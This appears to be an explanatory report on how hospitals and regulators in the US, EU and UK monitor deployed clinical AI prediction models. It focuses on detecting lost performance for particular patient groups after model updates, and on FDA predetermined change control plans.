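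A 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues covered 692 AI devices registered with the FDA and found that 9% of the approvals included a prospective study for surveillance after release. Dolin and colleagues cite this review when they state that only 9% of registered AI health care tools have a surveillance plan for that period. But a manufacturer could monitor its device in some other way, or have a plan that the public documents don't mention. The figure therefore shows how rarely manufacturers disclose such studies, and can't be used to estimate how many devices go unmonitored. Even a disclosed study might not reveal forgetting, because it might report only average performance.

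There is also little evidence about which monitoring methods work. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, calls the evidence on specific methods "sparse and heterogeneous". Feng and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested continuous monitoring and updating on simulated data or on a single private dataset. Public databases often shift patients' dates to protect privacy, which blurs the changes over time that a monitor is supposed to detect. A hospital choosing a method to detect a loss of performance on one earlier task therefore has few published comparisons to guide it.

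Some medical centres have built their own systems. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe a framework in use at Stanford Health Care, which divides monitoring into three parts:

- **System integrity** covers whether the software is running, whether it produces errors, and whether changes to other hospital systems have affected it.
- **Performance** covers whether the model stays accurate as medical practice and patient data change.
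- **Impact** covers whether clinicians and patients still benefit.

For every model, staff write a plan that states what to measure, when to review it, who must act if a measure changes and what that person should do. The plan addresses a common weakness of monitoring, that an alarm may reach nobody with the authority to respond.

Monitoring system integrity could catch an update that misread a laboratory result, but it would miss forgetting, because a model that had forgotten something would still run without errors. Monitoring performance would catch the loss only if the plan included the affected group and set a minimum performance level based on the old version. Monitoring impact might miss the loss because patients could still benefit on average. A test of earlier tasks would therefore fit well within the framework, but someone has to write it into the plan. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge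 that monitoring is costly for health systems with limited resources, and that departments may disagree about what counts as success.

*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center designed its monitoring system around the people who will use it. A clear display could help staff notice a decline in a model's performance for one group of patients, provided the system calculates a figure for that group.

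Monitoring is more useful when an alarm leads directly to action. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that hospitals run on their own computers to deploy and monitor imaging models. If a model breaches its limits, the hospital retests it in silent mode and returns to an earlier version if it can't fix the problem. This could limit the harm from a bad update, but only if something triggers the alarm. In the rural site example, a limit on overall performance would not have triggered it.

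In 2022, Feng and colleagues proposed that hospitals create AI-QI (AI quality improvement) units, which would serve all clinical departments and bring together clinicians, statisticians, IT staff and model developers. A unit could be part of an existing biostatistics or epidemiology department, or of a new department for clinical AI. Its staff would report the models' current performance to clinicians, investigate alarms and work with vendors on updates. Because this is a proposal, it doesn't show how well such units perform.

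A unit like this would be well placed to notice forgetting because it would bring together information that is otherwise scattered. IT staff may know when the vendor installed a new version, while clinicians at one site know that the alerts have missed several patients since. A statistician might have both facts but lack the old version's results. IHI describes a smaller arrangement in which a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional share responsibility for each model. That may be more realistic for a hospital that can't afford a whole department, although the same few people could have to oversee dozens of models.

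### Radiology audits and software updates

In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists gives UK imaging and cancer departments more specific advice on updates. It recommends that departments keep an inventory of every AI device, with the current software version and the year the department installed it. Departments should also name someone responsible for monitoring, and be especially alert after any change to the AI, the scanners or the image-processing software. The College also suggests that they ask suppliers whether they retest performance after updates, whether they support local retesting, and how the device performs by sex, age and ethnicity.

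The guidance recommends regular audits and describes two for an AI tool that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In the simpler audit, staff review the X-rays that the tool flagged and count how many flags were correct. This gives the PPV but can't reveal missed cases, so a tool that had stopped recognising collapsed lungs in one group of patients could pass. In the more thorough audit, software searches the radiologists' reports for collapsed lungs and compares the findings with the tool's results, and staff then review the disagreements. This would find many of the cases that the tool missed, but not those that the radiologist also missed.

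A department can also track how often the tool and the radiologists disagree. In the guidance's example, a rise from 3% to 8% between two audits could lead to a targeted review. A loss in a small group might never cause a rise that large. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the cases and the tool becomes wrong about every one of them. If disagreement stays at 3% for everyone else, the overall rate will be 7.85%. To detect such a loss, a department would have to calculate the rate separately for the groups it wants to protect. The guidance gives related advice, which is to look for patterns in the errors, such as one type of abnormality that the tool consistently misses.

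An appendix describes two cases in which a software update changed an AI tool's results. In one, a breast screening site upgraded the software on its mammography machines. The upgrade changed the contrast and processing of the images, but the AI model stayed the same. The tool's recall rate tripled, and it flagged nearly half of all mammograms for further assessment. The site corrected the problem by choosing a new threshold for the new images. This was dataset shift, not forgetting, and counting the tool's flags was enough to reveal it. That count might barely change if the tool stopped recognising a rare cancer.

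The other case involved an update to the AI tool itself, which measures lung nodules (small growths) on CT scans. Staff noticed discrepancies soon after the update and audited scans that both versions had analysed. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the size measurements differed enough to change follow-up decisions.

This is direct evidence that an update can change results for many patients in clinical use, but it doesn't show that the tool forgot anything. The guidance doesn't report which version was right, or whether the vendor had retrained the model. The new version might have found nodules that the old one missed, or lost the ability to find some that the old one found. To find out, radiologists would have to review the scans on which the versions disagreed and record which was right for each type of nodule and each group of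 patients.

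## What does the US regulator require when a manufacturer changes a model?

Before releasing an update like the one to the lung nodule tool, a US manufacturer must work out whether it needs the FDA's permission. It does if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already authorised that change in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA advises manufacturers to include in these plans tests that could catch many cases of forgetting. But manufacturers propose which patient groups to test and how much loss to accept, and they may replace old test data with new.

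### Which prediction models count as medical devices

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from that definition, including programs for hospital administration and for keeping patient records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). It also removed some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that such software has to meet four criteria. In simplified form, they are:

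- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from monitoring equipment or laboratory test devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
- It gives a health care professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations.

A model that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is a device. Models that use ordinary patient records are harder to classify, and the FDA revised its guidance on them in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of that language but left it in at least one place, perhaps by oversight.

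Software that makes urgent predictions still counts as a device. The FDA's examples of devices include software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The CITI Program, a research training provider, lists sepsis alerts among the functions that remain devices. This is the FDA's interpretation of the law, and it doesn't mean that every sepsis model in use has FDA authorisation.

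The FDA appears more lenient about some longer-range predictions, such as the risk of death and complications in the years after a lung transplant. A score like Scotland's SPARRA, which predicts admissions over 12 months, might therefore be more likely than a sepsis alert to escape US regulation, provided doctors could review the basis for it. If it did, the FDA would have no authority over its updates.

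The FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), doesn't consider it a fundamental shift, because the FDA kept many of its existing policies. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, object that it is unusual for the FDA to make more than minor policy changes without first inviting public comment.

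### When a change needs a new submission

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices. Most reached the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale (the predicate). Manufacturers of new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices can use the De Novo route. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires clinical evidence.

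For a device cleared through a 510(k), the manufacturer must file a new submission before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to its intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval (PMA) is broader and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. The FDA requires manufacturers to record smaller changes in their own quality systems, and PMA holders also list them in periodic reports.

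The word "could" means that the duty to submit can apply even when a manufacturer doesn't know that an update is harmful. But the manufacturer makes the first assessment. If a retrained sepsis model misses twice as many influenza patients, the change clearly needs a submission, but a manufacturer that has checked only average sensitivity may sincerely believe that nothing significant has changed.

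The Congressional Research Service notes that this system suits devices that change little after release, because the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time. A manufacturer that wanted to retrain a model every few months could need a new submission each time. Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are meant to avoid this by having the FDA assess the planned changes, and the tests for them, along with the original device.

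### Which parts are law and which are advice

Congress gave predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer can change a device without a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised and the device keeps its intended use. The FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements for the changes, and a duty to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended.

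The FDA's detailed advice on testing is in guidance it published in December 2024. The notice announcing it, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), states that the guidance "is not binding on FDA or the public". A manufacturer can use a different approach if that approach satisfies the law.

FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025) reports that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The main advice seems to remain. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the August version and describes the same three-part plan and much the same tests as the 2024 text.

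But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer has to follow it. The FDA warns that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines. The agency can respond by, for example, seizing the device or seeking an injunction. A test that the guidance only recommends therefore becomes enforceable once it is in an authorised plan. If the plan contains no test for rural patients, the manufacturer can follow it without checking how the model performs on them.

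### What goes into a plan

The first part of a PCCP, the description of modifications, lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends that manufacturers include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test. These may include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving performance for a group that had too few patients in the original data. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether all hospitals will get the same version. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them.

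The second part is the modification protocol, which covers four subjects:

- **Data management:** how the manufacturer will collect new data, establish the correct answer for each patient, and keep test data away from the developers.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining.
- **Performance evaluation:** which measures and statistical tests the manufacturer will use, and what results an update must achieve.
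- **Update procedures:** how the manufacturer will install the update, inform users and monitor the results.

The manufacturer should commit to recording any test failure it cannot resolve and to not releasing the change that failed. If it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, it may repeat the test.

*Small Change* (2025), an FDA Law Blog post by lawyers who advise manufacturers, says that most companies' usual test protocols may cover only performance evaluation, so companies may have to get the rest of the required documentation from other sources.

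In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It compares the device with that change against the unchanged device, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This could reveal a conflict between two updates that each look safe, such as a new alert threshold and a retrained model that gives lower scores.

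The FDA also recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling that the device has a PCCP and that updates may alter its performance. After an update, the manufacturer should describe what changed, which data it used and how well the device now performs. In an appendix, the FDA asks manufacturers how users will see the version number when they look at a result, and whether users can decline an update. Showing the version number with each result would give hospitals some of the version records they need for their own tests.

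The advice on monitoring is looser. The FDA "anticipates" that manufacturers will monitor safety and performance as they make changes. In the appendix, it asks whether the manufacturer has a risk-based plan for monitoring the device in real use and, if not, why it doesn't need one. It also asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning to a previous version, "if applicable". A manufacturer could therefore propose a PCCP without a monitoring or rollback plan, though the FDA could refuse to authorise it.

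### Would the guidance prevent forgetting?

None of the appendix questions mentions forgetting by name, but several parts of the December 2024 text would help to detect it.

| Protection | What the FDA recommends |
|---|---|
| Retesting abilities the update was not meant to change | Yes, for abilities in the device's specifications |
| Comparing the update with the original version | Yes, and with the most recent version |
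| Testing patient groups separately | The manufacturer should identify high-risk groups that need evaluation |
| Keeping a fixed test set from earlier periods | No |
| Running earlier patients' data through the new version | The FDA asks whether the manufacturer will do this |

The first recommendation is the closest to a regression test. Manufacturers should check that an updated device is still "maintaining the specifications that are not part of the modification" but that the modification might affect. Brown and Szewczyk interpret this as checking that these specifications do not degrade. If a device's specifications include a minimum sensitivity for wrist fractures, an update that improves detection of ankle fractures must still meet that minimum. But if a sepsis model's only specification is an average sensitivity for all adults, the updated model can meet it while getting much worse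 at small hospitals.

Comparing each update with both the original and the latest version protects against bio-creep better than either comparison alone, but a model can still lose gains made since the original. Suppose a model's sensitivity rises from 80% to 89% over several updates, and the plan allows a loss of up to five points in each comparison. If the next four updates each lose three points, sensitivity falls to 77%. Every update would be within five points of both the original and the version before it, so all four could pass if the test sets were large enough. One appendix question refers to "previously validated versions, including the original version", and a manufacturer that compared each update with all of them would catch this decline.

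Comparing versions won't reveal that the new one performs worse for some patients if the test set leaves those patients out. The FDA wants manufacturers to explain how older data will be "complemented or replaced by newer data", so that the results reflect current patients and standards of care. This is sensible, but a manufacturer that replaces its test data with data from a year with hardly any influenza could miss a drop in performance for influenza patients. Adding the new data to the old would avoid this.

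The FDA repeatedly tells manufacturers to consider race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age, and its questions about data collection also cover hospital sites. It doesn't set a minimum number of patients for each group or recommend that the model pass its tests in each group separately. A manufacturer could include rural hospitals in its test data in the right proportion and still report only the overall result. FDA reviewers can ask for more detail before they authorise the plan, but a problem in one group could go unnoticed if they don't ask about that group.

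The FDA asks, near the end of a long list of questions, whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data when the data are available, and whether it plans to tell people about clinically meaningful differences. The question about rerunning data deserves more attention than its placement suggests, because a rerun would directly reveal prediction flips, including those that cancel out in the average.

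### Taking a sepsis model through a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles a sepsis alert. Intensive care software analyses signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the PCCP, the retrained version must produce significantly fewer false alarms and keep sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's.

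Suppose a company has a similar plan for a sepsis model used in adult wards. The plan lets it retrain the model once a year using the same inputs and release the same version to every hospital. The margin for sensitivity is five percentage points. The company tests its first update on 31,000 patients. The 1,000 with sepsis are the same patients as in the three-hospital test in the section on testing updates, including 100 from the small rural hospital.

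| | Original version | Update | Limit in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 1,000 sepsis cases | 80% | 81.5% | No more than 5 points lower |
| False alarms among 30,000 patients without sepsis | 3,600 | 3,000 | Significantly fewer |
| Sensitivity, 100 rural sepsis cases | 80% | 68% | None |

The update passes. PPV also rises, from 18% to 21%. The company records the change, revises the labelling and releases the update without a new submission. The new labelling accurately reports better sensitivity and fewer false alarms, but staff at the rural hospital cannot tell from those figures that their alerts now miss 32% of sepsis cases, up from 20%.

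If the plan had applied the same five-point margin to rural patients, the update would have failed. The company could then retrain the model with more rural records, if the plan's retraining methods allow that, and test it again. It might also want to release the update only to the two larger hospitals, but that would probably need a new submission because the plan requires every hospital to have the same version. A manufacturer that wants the option of leaving one hospital on the old version should include that in its original plan.

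Manufacturers have a practical reason not to set limits for many groups, because a harmless update can easily fail the limit for a group with few cases. They could set strict limits only for the few groups at highest risk.

Some other changes would fall outside this plan:

- **A different definition of sepsis:** In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different standard for the correct answer. It needs a new submission. The same would apply if the sepsis company tested its update against a definition that wasn't in the plan.
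- **Earlier warnings:** In the intensive care example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this new ability without a new submission, because the plan had no method for testing it.
- **Use in children:** The original model was for adults, so adding children would extend it to patients outside its intended use.

### How many devices have a plan

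Eglovitch counted 43 plans among the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or about 5%. Manufacturers of the other devices still need a new submission for any retraining that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA has authorised plans through all three routes to market, according to Healthcare Dive.

Brown and Szewczyk argue that a plan can help a manufacturer bring improvements to market much faster. But the manufacturer has to know in advance what it will want to change and how it will test the result. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission. An ordinary submission may be less trouble for a company that expects to retrain its model once in several years, if at all.

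### Criticism of the FDA's approach

Some critics think the problem starts well before the first update. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and published research for every AI device authorised up to December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission. Lunde partly blames the practice of authorising devices because they resemble earlier ones.

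The search would have missed manufacturers' private tests, so it doesn't show that the other devices went untested. But the criticism also applies to updates. If nobody knows whether the original version helped patients, evidence that a new version is about as accurate doesn't show that it helps them either.

Under Section 515C, a manufacturer that uses a competitor's device with a PCCP as its predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one later changed under the plan. An update that lost some accuracy therefore can't lower the standard for other manufacturers' devices. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

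People also disagree about whether the FDA needs more power. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the changes in law it would need to oversee AI devices as it thinks best. Congress later ordered the FDA to report on its powers to monitor these devices after deployment, and set a deadline of 90 days after the agency's 2026 budget passed. According to the Congressional Research Service, others consider existing law adequate and already flexible. For example, it allows the FDA to exempt some moderate-risk devices from premarket submissions, and the agency has considered doing this for several types of AI radiology device.

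That flexibility would save manufacturers work but also remove a point at which the FDA could ask about forgetting. The agency says its approach to PCCPs would often be the "least burdensome" way to support changes while keeping devices safe and effective. The case for reducing the burden is stronger for PCCPs than for exemptions, because the FDA still reviews the tests before it authorises a plan.

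The FDA would also need staff to use any new powers. An August 2025 ProPublica analysis, cited in the FDA Group's newsletter, found that the FDA's device centre had lost more than 20% of its staff since the start of the Trump administration.

### Monitoring rules still in preparation

Manufacturers of AI devices must report adverse events, as other device manufacturers do. The FDA has several projects under way that could add to this requirement, but none has yet produced a binding rule on monitoring for lost abilities.

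In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices from development through use. According to Greenlight Guru's *FDA Guidances on AI-Enabled Devices*, the draft covers what information manufacturers should include in a submission, why the FDA wants it and where to put it, and makes recommendations on transparency and bias. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing this guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The final version would still be advice, like the guidance on PCCPs.

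In September 2025 the FDA also invited comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text, and asked for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists. There is even disagreement about whether to treat generative AI as a device, and the Congressional Research Service describes a proposal to regulate it more like a health care provider. As of June 2026, the Service had found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device, so the unfinished lifecycle guidance matters more than these questions for the prediction models now in hospitals.

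The most practical step so far is a contract to collect evidence from hospitals. In December 2026 ECRI (2026), a US nonprofit that works on health care safety, announced that the FDA had hired it to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference in November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help develop a way to measure the devices' performance over time. Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value.

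According to a post on a medical AI blog, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. On that schedule, the first full year of data from all the hospitals would not be available until 2028.

A national system could help detect forgetting by combining cases from many small hospitals. ECRI would have to record which model version each hospital used and when that version changed, and report cases from rural hospitals separately.

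ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and has begun receiving reports. These reports should help with faults that clinicians can see, such as a sudden rise in false alarms, but probably less with missed cases.

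## What do European Union and United Kingdom rules require of manufacturers?

Manufacturers in the EU and the UK don't yet have a well-established equivalent of the US change plan. When they update a model, they usually have to judge whether the change is big enough to need an independent assessor's review. Neither the EU nor the UK explicitly requires them to prove that the new version still handles every earlier task, but an assessor can ask for that evidence. Both require manufacturers to look for lost performance after release.

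### How the EU treats a change to certified software

The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software with a medical purpose, including prediction and prognosis. It divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It belongs in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis alert could arguably belong in class IIb or class III.

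Devices in class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated to assess devices. For a class III device, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions for using the device. A company that retrains a class III sepsis model to reduce false alarms needs this approval even if it is sure the new version is better, because the rule also covers improvements.

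For most devices in classes IIa and IIb, the notified body certifies the manufacturer's quality system and checks the technical files of only a sample of devices. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to the quality system or to the range of devices it covers. A manufacturer could therefore retrain a class IIb model under its existing procedures without the notified body examining that update.

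The regulation uses the term "significant change" more narrowly, for devices certified under the older EU directives. These can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, as long as their design and intended purpose don't change significantly. Under guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national regulators, changing an algorithm is significant, but correcting an error that poses no safety risk is not. Retraining is harder to classify because it can change a model's parameters without changing its design.

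Manufacturers must validate their software and keep its clinical evidence up to date, whatever its class. If a manufacturer sells a sepsis model for all adult inpatients, the evidence has to support its use in all of them, so a notified body has good reason to ask about small hospitals. But the regulation sets no minimum performance for each hospital or patient group, and it doesn't require manufacturers to keep test sets from earlier periods.

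Device identifiers help hospitals notice that a model has changed. The manufacturer must assign a new identifier when a change affects the software's original performance, its safety or the way it interprets data. A hospital that records these identifiers can find out which version was running when the model missed a patient.

### Surveillance in the EU

Manufacturers must actively and systematically collect data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. Their surveillance plan must include indicators and threshold values for reassessing whether the device's benefits still outweigh its risks. They must also update a safety report at least once a year for devices in classes IIb and III.

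In principle, these duties cover forgetting. The regulation's definition of an incident includes "deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device", so deterioration counts even if the manufacturer hasn't found a software bug. If the deterioration has led, or might lead, to a patient's death or a serious decline in health, the manufacturer generally has to report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in the most serious cases.

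The weakness is that the manufacturer must first notice the loss, and the regulation largely lets it choose which indicators to track. A company that tracks only overall sensitivity could follow its monitoring plan for years without discovering a loss at one small hospital.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a second set of requirements for high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. The Act calls the company responsible for such a system its provider. For a medical device, this will normally be the manufacturer.

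A provider must put a high-risk system through a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Unplanned retraining is therefore not automatically substantial. The provider must first judge whether the system still complies, and one that looks only at average accuracy may conclude that it does.

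The exemption for planned changes resembles the US change plan. In the original technical documentation, the provider describes the changes and the measures that will keep the system compliant, and the notified body assesses them at the outset. The Act states this exemption explicitly for systems that continue to learn after release. Its general definition of "substantial modification" also excludes other planned changes, so a locked model that the manufacturer retrains once a year should qualify too.

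However, an exemption under the AI Act doesn't carry over to device law. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (June 2025) is regulators' joint guidance on how the two laws interact. According to OpenRegulatory's explainer of the guidance, a substantial modification under the AI Act is a separate concept from a significant change to a device, so manufacturers have to apply both tests. One assessment covers both laws, because the notified body includes the AI Act's requirements when it assesses the device. But a planned retraining that is exempt under the AI Act could still need the notified body's approval as a change to a class III device.

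The AI Act comes closer than the Medical Device Regulation to requiring tests of earlier tasks. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life. The technical documentation must report accuracy both overall and for the specific groups of people on whom the system is intended to be used. A sepsis model's provider could hardly leave out figures for older patients or women. It might argue that patients at rural hospitals are not such a group, but the Act also requires training and test data to take account of the geographical and practical setting where the system will be used.

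None of these provisions requires a comparison with the previous version. If a manufacturer declared a sensitivity of at least 70% for patients over 75, an update could reduce the model's actual sensitivity in that group from 85% to 72%, and the model would still meet the declared minimum.

### Feedback loops and monitoring under the AI Act

The Act requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to remove or reduce the risk of "biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which it calls feedback loops. This could apply to a sepsis model that keeps learning from records its own alerts have changed.

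The duty less clearly covers the same problem in a locked model. A manufacturer might retrain the model at its own offices on three years of altered records and release a new version. That version could contain the same distortion, but the manufacturer could argue that the released system did not learn while in use. The Act's general requirements on data quality would still apply. A model can also lose earlier abilities without any feedback loop, so complying with this duty wouldn't show that it still performs its earlier tasks.

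Providers must also monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime to check that they still comply with the Act. Where relevant, they must analyse how a system interacts with other AI systems. This matters for hospitals because, in simulations, one prediction model can make another less accurate by changing how clinicians treat patients. Device manufacturers can add these checks to their existing surveillance system.

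### What applies on 6 December 2026

The Medical Device Regulation's rules on changes and surveillance apply now. The AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices do not.

Those duties were due to start in August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. According to the law firm Freshfields, standalone high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

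The later date therefore applies to a sepsis model that needs a notified body's assessment. A model used to decide which emergency patients staff see first may have to comply sooner, because the Act lists emergency triage as a standalone high-risk use.

Systems put on the market before the deadline come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This could give manufacturers a reason to delay a major update, even one that would help patients. It also means some older models may never have to document their accuracy for specific groups.

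The Omnibus did not amend the Medical Device Regulation, which is not among the three amended regulations listed in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission separately proposed reforming that regulation in December 2025. The proposal would allow predetermined change control plans and move medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. The proposal has no effect on manufacturers unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

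### Britain's rules on software changes

Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulations, while Great Britain uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices in both. In Great Britain, Approved Bodies do the work of the EU's notified bodies.

If a device needs an Approved Body's certificate, its manufacturer must tell that body about significant or substantial changes, which may lead to a new assessment. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) acknowledges that these rules are hard to apply to AI. The main guidance predates modern AI devices, and many manufacturers look instead to newer EU guidance, which was not written for the British rules. Approved Bodies are still working out their own interpretations, so manufacturers often have to ask about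 each change individually.

Manufacturers register class I devices without this assessment by an Approved Body. The older classification rules put more software in class I than the EU's current regulation does. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a national commission on AI in healthcare found that manufacturers had placed many AI devices in class I themselves, so regulators had a limited understanding of their risks and benefits. If a manufacturer retrained the model in one of these devices, nobody outside the company would normally review the result before release.

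Since 16 June 2025, Great Britain has had stricter surveillance rules, similar to the EU's. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan and generally report serious incidents within 15 days. The MHRA notes that the rules assume performance changes in distinct, detectable steps, and that regulators usually act after an identifiable incident. Such rules are poorly suited to catching declines in performance that go unnoticed. The MHRA also says manufacturers lack clear advice on what to monitor, how often, and which signals count as a meaningful change.

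### Change plans in Britain

The MHRA supports predetermined change control plans, and in 2023 it published five guiding principles for them with the FDA and Canada's regulator. Under the principles, a plan should be limited in scope, based on risk, supported by evidence and transparent, and it should cover the device's whole life. The principles have no legal force, so a manufacturer can't use them to claim an exemption from reassessment.

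The draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 would give change plans a legal basis. According to the MHRA, the provisions cover only devices that need an Approved Body's assessment, which leaves out class I devices and general laboratory tests. The provisions were still in draft when the agency reported on them in summer 2026. Until they become law, a British manufacturer can write a change plan and discuss it with its Approved Body, but the plan doesn't give the manufacturer a legal right to skip a review.

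### What the AI Airlock tests found

The MHRA has been using the AI Airlock, a programme in which it examines real products with their developers, to test how such plans might work. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and involved seven products chosen from 51 applications.

One was Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that uses a language model to summarise patients' records. Its plan covered changes to the language model, the model's instructions, the tool's reference data and its monitoring. The developers measured qualities such as completeness and the rate of invented content during routine monitoring and before each change. Under the plan, a change could not go ahead if the tool missed a threshold. A sepsis model's manufacturer could use the same arrangement, but it would protect the rural hospital only if the manufacturer measured performance there.

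MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports participants' views, not agency policy, from a February 2026 discussion of this tool and two others. Participants thought that switching to another version of the underlying language model would usually be too big a change to include in a plan. The Safe Summarisation team had included such changes, classing them as major or minor depending on how closely the new model was related to the old one. The participants' caution seems justified for preventing forgetting, since a model from the same family can still perform differently on particular kinds of patient records.

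The workshop also considered DeepX AI, which helps assess skin lesions for cancer. British datasets contain few images of darker skin, so the model's overall accuracy could mask poor performance for patients with darker skin. The developers wanted a plan that would let them retrain the model when surveillance revealed such a gap. Among the participants' concerns about change plans, the most relevant here is MHRA's question of how to improve results for one group without making them worse for another. Testing only the group that the update is meant to help would not show whether results for other groups had worsened.

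Participants strongly agreed that manufacturers should track the combined effect of small updates, which would help prevent bio-creep, but they didn't settle how much change should trigger a reassessment. They also felt that a plan shouldn't include changes that the manufacturer can't monitor adequately. That rule would be hard to meet at small hospitals, where even a ten-point fall in sensitivity can take more than a year to detect.

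The third tool, Eye2Gene, uses eye scans to help identify inherited retinal disease. Its developers hope to add more genes over time, so a fixed test set would cover less and less of what the tool does. Participants thought the test set would probably have to change, but recognised that this could change the standard the regulator had agreed to. Adding new cases while keeping the original ones as a separate test set would avoid this problem.

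Another developer compared two versions of PANProfiler, which analyses tissue slides for signs of bowel cancer. The second version performed better after the developer improved its data and refined the model, and its intended purpose and risk class stayed the same. The developer concluded that current rules could in principle accommodate such an update, but manufacturers need clearer guidance on whether such an update counts as significant. Better average performance shouldn't settle that question, because the new version could still get some cases wrong that the old one got right.

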